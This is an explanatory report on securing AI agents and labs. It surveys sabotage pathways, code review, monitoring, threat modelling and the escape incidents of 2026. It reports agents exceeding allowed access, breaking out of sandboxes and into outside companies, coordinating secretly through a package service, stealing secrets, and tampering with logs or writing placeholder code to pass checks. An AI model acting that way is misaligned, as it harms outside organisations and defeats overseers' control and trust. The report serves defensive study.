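| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Important experiments, or the code behind them | Code review, and further study of results the company relies on | All three |
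| Backdoors in code that later misaligned models could use | The ability to contribute to shared code | Human review before merging, and limits on network traffic | All three |
| Poisoned training data for later models | A part in writing or editing the data | Automatic filters and manual spot checks | All three |
| Leaks of the developer's confidential information | Internal documents or code, and a route to the internet | Approval of unfamiliar commands, and limits on who can read what | 2025 only |
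| Copying model weights to an outside server and running there | The weights, and a route out for a very large file | Limits on outgoing traffic, and a second employee's approval | All three |
| A lasting rogue deployment (agents running without permission) inside the company | Computing chips, or privileged access to a model | Staff who notice unexplained use of chips or unusual traffic | All three |
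| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Important research work at those companies | The other companies' own oversight | 2025 and February 2026 |
| Skewed information for major governments | Wide use by decision-makers and their advisers | Governments' caution in adopting AI, and officials who notice odd recommendations | 2025 and February 2026 |

Leaks, copied weights and rogue deployments depend mostly on what the agent can access, while the other six pathways work mainly through things somebody asked it to produce. Network limits may make a backdoor harder to use, but defending against these six generally depends on who checks the work.

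A later list may omit a pathway that is still open. Anthropic (2025) considered leaks the least well mitigated of the nine pathways, and the most likely to cause a significant incident, because a leak takes little skill and few actions. It also thought leaks would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways, which may be why the later lists omit them. A company that doesn't develop AI might well rank leaks first. The April list dropped the pathways involving governments and other AI developers because Anthropic hadn't released Mythos Preview for general use.

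METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that each of the nine pathways added little catastrophic risk for Claude Opus 4, the model under review. But it found significant gaps in the information about two of them, targeted sabotage and poisoned training data.

### How often a model would have to misbehave

For each pathway, Anthropic estimates how many harmful actions a model would need to take and how difficult they would be. Sandbagging is easy, but a model would have to do it very often for it to matter. Inserting backdoors might take only a few actions but would require much more skill.

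The fewer harmful changes an agent makes, the better a review process has to be at catching each one. Suppose the process catches 10% of harmful changes, each independently of the others. If the agent makes 30, there is a 96% chance that the process catches at least one. If it makes three, the chance is only 27%. Anthropic argues that catching a fairly low percentage of attempts would probably be enough, because the first discovery would lead the company to look for the rest. This argument is convincing if the agent makes 30 changes, but much less so if it makes three.

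A single act of sandbagging can look just like an honest mistake, so a reviewer may catch plenty of bad work without suspecting that it was deliberate. Anthropic therefore relies on people to stay involved in every critical part of its research. In 2025 it thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed to complete a particular experiment or safeguard. In February 2026 it raised that estimate to quadruple.

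Part of the protection comes from the models' ordinary unreliability. Staff check Mythos Preview's work because they know it writes vulnerable code and overstates research results. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models improve. A reviewer who has found no bugs in the last thousand changes may be tempted to skim.

### What the reviewers see

At Anthropic, a person must review code before it enters a shared codebase. A Claude model also reviews it, but in February 2026 its review couldn't block a change. Human review covers the large majority of the nontrivial code that Anthropic uses directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some of its research code. An agent working on a safety experiment may therefore face less scrutiny than one working on the company's servers, even though the experiment could influence whether Anthropic considers a model safe.

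Anthropic checks training data more lightly. It runs automatic filters over much of the data, but not all, and staff examine samples by hand. In February, it rated these checks as a moderate safeguard against poisoning. In April, it rated the checks and its monitoring together as a weak safeguard.

Research judgement is even harder to review. Anthropic expects its monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results. If an AI advises a research team against an experiment and the team agrees, there may be no result to check.

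### How much code people can read

Human review also takes time. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into Rust. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, ran up to about 64 copies of Claude at once, and they ported about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, or about 48,600 lines a day.

If a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour, each day's output would take about 122 hours to review, a full day's work for 15 people. At 200 lines an hour, it would take 30 people.

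Even this is an underestimate, because 535,000 is the size of the original program without its comments. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines. Reviewing them all at 400 lines an hour would take about 229 hours for each day of the project. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so a minute's output would take more than three hours to review.

One person could still have read all the million lines in about 2,500 hours, or 63 working weeks. Sumner estimates that writing the new version by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, so even with a full review the project would have needed less than half the labour. But the project would then have taken much longer than 11 days, unless Sumner could find dozens of qualified reviewers at short notice. A company that wants the full speed of its agents has to accept some code that nobody has read.

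### Tests, automated review and staged release

Sumner relied heavily on tests. Bun already had a large test suite, written in a language that the port didn't affect. The suite made more than a million checks on each of the three systems for which Sumner gives figures. Sumner merged the new version only after it passed the whole suite on all six supported platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped.

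Users still ran into 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and now didn't), all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Nobody has suggested that any of them was deliberate, but a deliberate flaw could also get through a million checks, as these mistakes did.

Bun was also unusually well suited to testing, because the old program showed what the new one should do. A new feature has no such reference, so if the coding agent writes both the feature and its tests, somebody needs to review the tests too.

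An agent can pass a check without having done the task. At one stage, Sumner asked Claude to make all the code compile, and it replaced some of the functions causing errors with placeholders. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions.

Tests can also check that a change hasn't weakened security, regardless of who made it or why. For example, if two of Anthropic's machines should never exchange traffic, an automatic test confirms that they can't. But this only works if somebody has thought of the rule and written a test for it.

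Automated review can cover far more code than people can. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change to Bun. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They caught real bugs, including serious memory errors in code that had compiled and looked plausible.

Separating the author from the reviewers helps because the reviewers have no stake in getting the change accepted. It helps less against a misaligned model, because these reviewers are copies of the author.

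Sumner also read much of the code, comparing the old and new versions side by side, and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching the differences. That may be the best use of one person's time on a project this size, but the company learns more from it about how well the process handles ordinary mistakes than about any line that no person has read.

With staged release, a company gives a new version to a few users first and withdraws it if something breaks. This limits the damage only if the early stage is small. Sumner made the new Bun available in a test channel before its first numbered release, but Anthropic, which owns Bun, had already built it into its coding tool, Claude Code, in June. Willison (2026) found the unreleased version in his own copy of Claude Code and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

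Sumner reports that, apart from a faster start, barely anyone noticed the switch. This is good evidence that the new version doesn't crash in everyday use, but much weaker evidence against a flaw that matters only in rare conditions, because barely anyone would notice such a flaw until those conditions arose.

Staged release also works better for software than for other kinds of work. The company can replace a faulty program with the previous version, but if it has trained a model on bad data, it may have to train the model again. Withdrawing a false test result doesn't reverse decisions people have already made based on it.

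### Steering is different from reviewing

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure measures how much help the AI needs to finish its work, not how much of the code people check. An engineer who tells the coding agent to try a different library has steered the change but may never read the result.

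Even an engineer who reads the code an agent wrote for them isn't an independent reviewer. Someone who has spent the afternoon guiding an agent towards a solution is partly the solution's author and probably wants it merged. They may also have already accepted the agent's explanation of the problem. For the same reason, software companies usually ask a second engineer to review a colleague's code.

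The figure doesn't show that the other 12% went unreviewed, either. An agent could finish a change without help, and a person could then review every line. Conversely, Sumner steered the Bun port from beginning to end, so all of it would presumably count towards a figure like Google's, but he didn't read every line. A more useful figure for security would be the share of changes read before the merge by someone other than the person directing the agent.

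## Monitoring, logs and the power to stop a run

Review before a merge catches a harmful change only after the agent has finished it, so an operator who wants to catch harm sooner has to watch the agent while it works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to catch worrying behaviour early enough for a person or an automatic safeguard to step in. For the software company's coding agent, this could mean a program that checks each command, a log that stores the commands, and an alert to an engineer when something looks wrong.

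This oversight is also part of the attack surface. The monitoring program runs on a machine and logs in with a credential, the log sits in storage that some account can write to, and the engineer knows little beyond what is in the alert. If the agent can reach any of these, it may be able to change what its operator sees. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents came close to this when they read secrets that included credentials for a security monitoring tool.

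Losing oversight also makes other failures last longer. A stolen password might work for ten minutes if somebody notices the theft, or for months if nobody does.

### Five properties that oversight needs

Oversight has full coverage if monitoring and logs capture everything the agents do, wherever they run. A defender would ask which agents, machines or kinds of task nobody is watching. In mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all had gaps in how they monitored their capability tests. OpenAI already used monitors that read its models' reasoning, but had concentrated on internal coding rather than research. Anthropic admits that its security work in the spring missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". AISI had general security monitoring but nothing built to watch an evaluation as it ran. Testers had switched off the usual safeguards in these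 evaluations, so little else would have stopped an agent that the monitoring missed.

Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss rare events. Anthropic's four break-ins involved seven runs, and a random 5% sample would have had about a 30% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer would still have had to recognise the break-in.

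Oversight also needs records that the agent couldn't delete or rewrite even if it had full control of its own machine. A log kept only on that machine isn't enough, but a copy on a separate system should be, if it's written through an account that can add entries but not change them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Records also have to be kept for a long time. In August, Anthropic could find a break-in from January only because it still had the transcripts.

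Monitoring is independent if it keeps working when the system it watches has failed or been taken over by an attacker. A defender would look for anything the two share, such as a machine, a network or a credential store. At OpenAI, one secrets store held keys both to research systems and to a tool that monitored them. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the controls themselves, and to use several independent controls for each of prevention, detection and mitigation.

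A monitor can also depend on the agent for its information. When Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on the old incidents, they missed the one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, because they relied on the model's statement that its surroundings were simulated. They caught the other incidents in the test, and Anthropic is working to make them more robust. Network records would help, since they show which addresses a machine contacted regardless of how the model interpreted them.

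A response is timely if a person or program acts on an alert before the agent can do serious harm. How much the agent can do between the alert and the response varies a lot, even within one incident. Anthropic reports that each run in its incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a response that took three hours could still have prevented most of that work. But Mythos 5's package was online for only about an hour, and 15 systems installed it in that time.

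Someone needs the authority to stop the run and a tool that works. A defender might ask who can do this at three in the morning without anyone else's permission, and whether that person has ever tried. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November, tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop testing. A rehearsal can reveal, for example, that the stop command ends one run but leaves 50 others going.

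Strength in one property doesn't make up for weakness in another. An operator may keep excellent logs that nobody reads, or may alert the right person within a minute but allow only a director to stop the run.

### Detecting, understanding and containing

An organisation that says it responded "within an hour" could mean any of several periods. The time to detect runs from the start of the activity until somebody notices it. The time to understand runs from then until the operator knows what the agents are doing and whom it affects. The time to contain runs from detection until the agents can no longer continue. An operator can contain an incident before understanding it, and usually should.

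| Organisation | Activity began | First noticed | Contained | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26 May, when agents first got online through the package service | Around the same time, by an internal team | Partly on 5 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and shut down the last known version of the models on 29 July | 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |
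| Anthropic | April for the earliest of the first three incidents, January for the fourth | 24 July for the first three, August for the fourth | The runs had already ended. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July | In outline on 24 July, with a revised account on 9 September |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Within an hour of the alert | In outline over the following hours and days, with work on the causes continuing into October |

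OpenAI was the first to notice but took the longest to act. Axios lists the late-May sighting among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Another came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Agents had obtained administrator access to the service the day before, and they kept using it until the service crashed on 4 July.

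One plausible reason for the decision is that a hacking test is supposed to look like hacking. During such a test, responders can learn little from an alert about a network scan unless they know which machines the agent is allowed to scan. But the responders had also found messages between agents that were meant to work alone, and those messages weren't part of the test.

OpenAI's responders had identified the message board about a week before the outage of 5 and 6 July, but that knowledge seems to have been lost. OpenAI says that the board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response during the outage. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back online the next day.

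On 17 July, after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, 23 days after the June alert and nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Responders investigating a separate alert had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had found OpenAI's server name and the same outside storage account. OpenAI might have taken longer if Hugging Face hadn't investigated so well.

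The response on 19 July also shows how much can happen after an alert. OpenAI's timeline puts the alert at 12:03 UTC. Agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and had control of the machine hosting the package service by 15:59. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

Containment then took days because the agents had left so much behind. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI had apparently shut down all work involving the research model's family, but it later found another, little-used version, which it shut down on 29 July. Stopping runs therefore also depends on coverage, because a company has to know about a run before it can stop it.

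Anthropic was slow to detect the incidents but quick to respond. It discovered the April activity at least 12 weeks later, through the review that followed OpenAI's disclosure rather than through an alert. The first two affected companies it reached hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, before it had confirmed any incident. It identified three incidents the next day and notified the evaluation partner and the affected companies on 27 July. Stopping the evaluations prevented further harm, but it came too late to help those companies.

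The first search relied on an AI agent to look through the transcripts, and it missed the January incident, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the wider search that followed began with a scan of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review those at one minute each. A company with this many transcripts has little choice but to have a model read them, even though using Claude to check Claude's transcripts is a weakness.

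AISI contained its incident fastest. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that disguises the origin of traffic. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change the agent had proposed to a public project. The institute then stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

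For the people the agents had targeted, the episode lasted up to three days, and the response took only the last hour. Halving the response time would have shortened a three-day episode by less than 1%, while faster detection could have shortened it far more. AISI thinks purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI has since started monitoring evaluations as they run, and that it resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

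### OpenAI's new escalation rules

After the incident, OpenAI set a target for its monitors, which examine its models' available reasoning and actions, to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects the paged teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Paged responders can also end the experiment, and the company is working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

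The change in the default may matter more than the time limits. In June, the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they need a good reason to let a run continue. But a responder could still dismiss an alert like the June one as a false alarm, reasoning that hacking is expected in a hacking test. OpenAI's planned list of triggers should make this harder, because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which the June responders had seen.

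OpenAI also plans to specify who decides to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Choosing who approves a restart deserves as much care as choosing who pauses work, given what followed the restart on 7 July. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task, so that responders don't have to track down each run.

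If both periods ran to their limit, a pause would come an hour after the activity surfaced. On 19 July, that would have been about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. A pause after an hour would have come too late for Mythos 5's package. When actions do damage this quickly, a program has to intervene before a person can. When Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations detects an attempt to escape or aggressively probe a test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

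Anthropic asks outside evaluators to monitor continuously too, and to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. A monitor with a list of permitted targets can distinguish an assigned attack from a real one, which would help with the confusion that may have affected OpenAI in June.

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue, so a page would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents. Both companies built or expanded these monitors after learning what had gone wrong, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

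False alarms are the main drawback of pausing by default. If a company ran 20,000 evaluations a day and its monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, responders would face 20 false alarms a day, which would take ten hours to handle at 30 minutes each. People who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left the environments in use for longer.

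Many of these monitors read the model's visible reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the UK institute's December report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that this reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal. That makes evidence from other sources more important. OpenAI is adding sensors on its machines, tripwires that normal work should never set off, and a common baseline of network and account monitoring across its research systems. It also plans to test these controls regularly with automated probes.

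## How defenders list the attack surface

An operator can't monitor a route nobody knows about, so defenders try to list everything an agent could affect before deciding what to watch. This is a form of threat modelling. Most of the steps are older than AI agents, and governments adapted some of them for agents in guidance published in 2026.

### Inventories and boundaries

A security engineer at the software company would start by listing the assets worth protecting, the identities the agent can act under, the tools it can call, and the data that flows between them. The company's assets include its source code, the customer database, the keys in the secrets store and the product it ships. Brauchler adds some that are easy to overlook, such as secrets written into a model's prompt and the computing power the model runs on. The coding agent's identities are its repository key, its account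 on the package service and the account that runs its commands. Its tools are a command line, a package installer and a way to propose changes. The engineer would draw the data flows as arrows on a diagram, with packages coming in, proposed changes going out, and a copy of every command going to a log.

Some organisations don't know which agents they have. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry in which every agent has its own identity, and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. If a company has registered 12 agents and its servers are running 15, it has to identify the other three before it can list what they reach. Agents that can start other agents make such gaps more likely.

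An AI developer's list needs more entries than this. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. (A September 2026 executive order made "super intelligence" the US government's new term for AI in general.) The agencies ask developers to map the ways an agent could leave something behind or communicate without permission. They single out channels for copying a model's weights or running a model where nobody is monitoring it.

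The engineer then draws the trust boundaries on the diagram and asks what checks happen wherever an arrow crosses one. The coding agent's diagram needs boundaries between the sandbox and the package service, between a proposed change and the main code, and between the agent's machine and the log. Engineers often draw a single boundary at the company's firewall and treat everything inside as equally trusted, but that helps little here because the agent starts inside the firewall.

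### Effective permissions and indirect routes

To find the agent's effective permissions, the engineer starts with what its accounts may do and looks for any further access this gives, such as a readable file that contains another password. The engineer adds each find to the list and searches again from there until there is nothing new to add. On the first pass, the engineer finds that the coding agent can read every file on its machine. On the second, the engineer finds the password to the customer database in one of those files. On the third, the engineer learns that the password allows both reading and changing customer records but gives no other access, so the search ends. The company's written policy mentions only the repository key and the package account.

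The same search works for services. From the package service, the engineer follows connections to the internet and the build system, and from there to the secrets store, as in the earlier reachability count. Some links run through people rather than network connections. If an engineer tends to run whatever commands the agent suggests, the agent can indirectly use that engineer's permissions.

The engineer also has to decide how unlikely a route must be before removing it from the list. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A route that depends on an undiscovered flaw in the package service therefore belongs on the list, although it may be less urgent than one that needs only a forgotten password. Since any service might have a flaw, the list could keep growing. One workable rule is to assume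 that any service that accepts input from something already on the list could be compromised, add it, and stop when there are none left to add.

### Owners, safeguards and a live check

Each route needs an owner, who must either close it or accept the risk. Routes through shared services often lack one, because the team that runs the package service and the build team may each assume the other is protecting the build system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations define risk ownership in their policies and classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. This classification helps an owner decide what to deal with first.

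Defenders also need to list the safeguard for each route, or write "none" if there isn't one. RAND's baseline controls are a convenient source of safeguards because RAND gives a reason for each control, and an engineer can check whether that reason applies to the route.

So far, the list is based on diagrams, settings and people's memories. The engineer must now check it against the running system by logging in with the agent's account and trying each route without doing damage. At the software company, the network rules should let the agent's machine contact only the package service, which would make the database password useless. But when the engineer tries the password, the database responds, because somebody opened the connection for an afternoon of debugging in the spring and never closed it.

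The finished table for this fictional agent might look like this.

| Route from the agent | What it could affect | Owner | Safeguard | Result of the live check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes to the code | Customers who run the product | Product engineering | A second engineer reviews every change | Works, though administrators can skip it |
| Packages installed in the sandbox | The agent's own machine | Platform team | A list of approved packages | Works |
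| Package service, then the internet | Outside organisations and people | Platform team | A gateway that allows a few addresses | Works |
| Package service, then the build system and secrets store | Passwords and keys for other systems | Disputed between two teams | None | Connection open |
| Packages that the build system collects | The finished product | Build team | A check of each package's signature | Switched off for internal packages |
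| Database password left on the machine | Customer records | Nobody | Network rules | Connection open |
| Log of the agent's commands | The company's knowledge of what the agent did | Security team | Copies on a system the agent can't write to | Works |

Three of the seven routes have no working safeguard, and the company's policy wouldn't have revealed any of them. In the live check, the engineer confirmed that the package service can connect to the build system but didn't try to take the build system over, so nobody knows how hard that would be.

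### When the list goes out of date

Suppose that the following month the company lets the agent comment on bug reports. The bug tracker emails every comment to the customer who filed the report, so this seemingly small change means the agent can now write to people outside the company, and the table needs an eighth row.

A list can also go out of date even if nobody changes the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a fictional organisation that reviewed its purchasing agent's permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents came to rely on the agent's output and trust its actions, so its mistakes could spread further than at first. The agencies recommend logging every change to identities and privileges, and auditing the logs for drift.

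Defenders need to review the attack surface again when the company deploys a new model, even if every setting stays the same, because a more capable model may get past a safeguard that stopped the old one. Repeating the full review after each change would take too much time, but the company can automate part of it. For example, a nightly script could try every connection that should be closed and alert the owner if one works.

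Official help with the safeguard column is incomplete. NIST plans "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI system. Its page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents only as proposed use cases. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued advice on agents in August that urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, according to Mascellino (2026) in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. *Cyber roundup*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, also lists threat modelling among the proposed measures.

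### What STRIDE catches

An engineer with a good diagram can still fail to think of a particular kind of harm. STRIDE is a standard list of six threat types that helps with this. It dates from an internal Microsoft memo by Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*. The letters stand for:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone or something else
- tampering, or changing data without authorisation
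- repudiation, or denying an action when nobody can prove who did it
- information disclosure
- denial of service, or making a system unusable
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights that one shouldn't have

A Microsoft chart pairs each threat with the security property it violates, such as spoofing with authentication and tampering with integrity. Microsoft used to ask its engineers to brainstorm threats from a diagram, but found that they did much better with some structure. In its *Threat modeling framework*, engineers consider each element of the data-flow diagram and its interactions. A diagram with ten elements produces up to 60 questions, many of which take only seconds to answer.

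STRIDE works well for break-ins, including those by agents. OpenAI's July 2026 incident involved all six threats. For example, agents forged an administrator credential (spoofing), planted software in a cache (tampering) and used a shared login that hid which run had done what (repudiation). An engineer who had asked the six questions about the package service beforehand might well have noticed the shared login and the writable cache, though they wouldn't have found the unknown flaws.

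### What STRIDE misses

STRIDE is much weaker at finding slow harm done through trusted work. Suppose that for a year, in one change out of 50, the coding agent writes slightly weaker security checks than it could. It uses its own account and edits only files it is allowed to edit. The log records every change under its name, and an engineer approves each one. Someone going through STRIDE's six questions could reasonably answer "no" to all of them.

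Of the six threat categories, tampering comes closest to covering an agent's poor work. Kohnfelder and Garg include "causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly", which might describe an agent that gets an engineer to merge a bad change. Weak checks could also let an outsider commit one of the six later. But some poor work never leads to a break-in. If the agent writes a test that misses the failures it should find, the company may release a worse product and never know why.

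Kohnfelder and Garg knew that the memo's six types didn't cover everything. They listed separately several threats that software can't fully address, including the rogue administrator, against whom they thought Microsoft could do very little. Another was "trust abuse", in which software from a trusted source violates a user's privacy requirements, intentionally or not. An agent with wide access partly resembles both. For these threats, Kohnfelder and Garg recommended relying on policies and procedures, and having each product team state clearly which ones it had left unaddressed.

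The software company could also ask, for everything the agent produces, who relies on it and what would happen if it were subtly wrong. The company would then add the agent's tests to the table, because managers use the test results to decide when to release the product.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider it insufficient to analyse a system one component at a time, because risks often come from the way components interact. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method in which an organisation starts with the losses it can't accept and works back to the ways its control over the system could fail to prevent them. If the company started with "a customer is hacked through our product", it would soon reach the code review, even though no component had broken and nobody had exceeded their permissions.

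### How experts ranked this work

Threat modelling takes skilled people's time, which they could spend on other defences. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) ranks projects that might improve AI security. Irregular and RAND led the work, and Buck Shlegeris was a co-author.

The researchers interviewed five experts and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met at a workshop, where they added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take, including the difficulty of coordinating it. Finally, two researchers searched for existing efforts with the same aim. The ranking combined these figures in one formula:

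Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term divides the credit for a project equally among everyone working on it, including the newcomer. Before averaging, the researchers converted the importance ratings from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one 5 counts as much as ten 4s.

Threat modelling of AI systems that attack the infrastructure hosting them scored 29.13 for importance, outside the top ten. Its cost-effectiveness of 0.65 put it fifth in the published table. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI had the highest importance, 46.89, but a cost-effectiveness of only 0.18. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which is about 45 for threat modelling and 260 for the deterrence strategy. Threat modelling ranked well because it seemed fairly important and either took much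 less effort than the more ambitious projects or had fewer people working on it. The published scores don't separate those two factors.

Threat modelling's exact rank means little. It came sixth on raw scores. The published table omits auditing, which ranked second and was also among the ten most important areas. Threat modelling's importance score also depends on very few people. Participants could skip projects, and with at most 14 raters, an average of 29.13 is possible only if eight people rated threat modelling and gave it two 5s, three 4s and three 3s. If one of the 5s had been a 4, its cost-effectiveness would have fallen to about 0.40, below every other area in the table. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small and that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

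They also disclose conflicts of interest. Irregular sells security testing and auditing, and could profit if companies follow several of the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs that this had influenced the work. The disclosure doesn't list threat modelling among the affected areas, but the proposed threat modelling projects include attack exercises of a kind that Irregular sells.

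The agenda defines this area as AI that attacks at the direction of a person or another AI system. Gekker and colleagues note that the vast majority of the work would also help if a model attacked without being directed to. One proposed project is a catalogue of the ways agents could attack infrastructure and how they differ from human attackers. For instance, an agent can run thousands of probes at once but can't plug in a USB device. This catalogue would give the software company's engineer something more specific than STRIDE to work through.

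### What a clean record can prove

A live check shows only which routes are open, so companies often look at past runs to judge whether the agent would use them. One bad run proves that the agent can misbehave in that setting, but a record with no bad runs only puts an upper limit on how often it does.

Suppose the coding agent has completed 1,000 runs without an incident. If the true incident rate were *p* per run, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − *p*)^1000. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3% and smaller when *p* is higher, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound. As a rule of thumb, the bound is three divided by the number of runs.

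A company that starts 2,000 runs a week could have a record of 1,000 clean runs and still expect up to six incidents a week. It would need about 300,000 clean runs to lower the bound on the incident rate to one in 100,000.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 1,000 runs came in ten batches, and all the runs in a batch behaved alike because they had the same task or could read each other's messages, the company would effectively have only ten observations, and the bound would be about 26%. The calculation further assumes that the company noticed every incident. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the original bound doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

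Finally, the bound holds only if the runs are alike in every way that affects whether the agent misbehaves, and a misaligned agent could break this assumption. An agent that misbehaves only when it finds an administrator's password will have a perfect record until it finds one. For the same reason, the bound stops applying when the configuration changes. The agent couldn't email customers through the bug tracker before the company connected it, so 1,000 earlier runs without an improper email are no evidence about what the agent will do now. The company has to start counting runs again, at least for the new route.

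Rates from different organisations are even harder to use. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs (0.004%), while the UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 (8.2%). The second rate is about 1,900 times the first, which is too large a gap to be chance. But the two organisations were counting different things, so the gap doesn't show that the institute's agents were that much more dangerous.

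Anthropic counted events from every past run in which a model could have got online, while the institute counted those from a single test with a deliberately open connection. Anthropic's six events were all break-ins at real organisations, but the institute also counted other behaviour, such as deceiving people.

Even the institute's 8.2% depends on how often it ran each model. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and nine of the ten with unsanctioned actions. If the institute had run all seven models equally often and each had kept its observed rate, the figure would have been about 3.4%.

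## How defenders reduce the attack surface

The software company's engineer found three routes without a working safeguard: a database password left on the agent's machine, a link from the package service to the build system, and a signature check that somebody had switched off. For each route, the engineer can remove the affordance, narrow it, isolate it, require someone's approval, or limit the damage if the agent misuses it. Removal protects best but takes the most away from the agent, so the engineer should start by removing whatever the agent doesn't need.

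### Removing access

Once an engineer deletes an agent's database password and closes its connection to the database, it no longer matters what the agent would have done with them. Defenders can remove any kind of access, and doing so has almost no downside when the agent's task never required the access or a safer substitute exists.

Instead of letting the agent contact a package service while it works, the company can build each sandbox with the packages already installed. This removes the agent's indirect route to the internet and the build system. The drawback is that unusual tasks may need packages that aren't in the sandbox. Suppose 300 packages would have been enough for 980 of the agent's last 1,000 runs. In the other 20, the agent would have had to stop and ask an engineer to add a package. Somebody also has to rebuild the sandbox whenever a package gets a security fix.

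OpenAI repaired its package service in early July 2026, and its agents were back online within days. After OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in, it blocked its research sandboxes from using the service and later removed the service from that environment. At first it also cut off all outbound network access from the sandboxes. Under its new rules, high-risk work cannot reach the internet directly or through another service, and can use only a cached web service when a task needs one. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research can fetch live pages.

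Defenders listing an agent's internet connections can easily overlook an ordinary service such as a DNS resolver, which turns web names into network addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that on 20 September an agent doing an information-search task used a DNS resolver to send queries to a public chatbot, although it wasn't supposed to have internet access. OpenAI had announced its new protections a month earlier, and said the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

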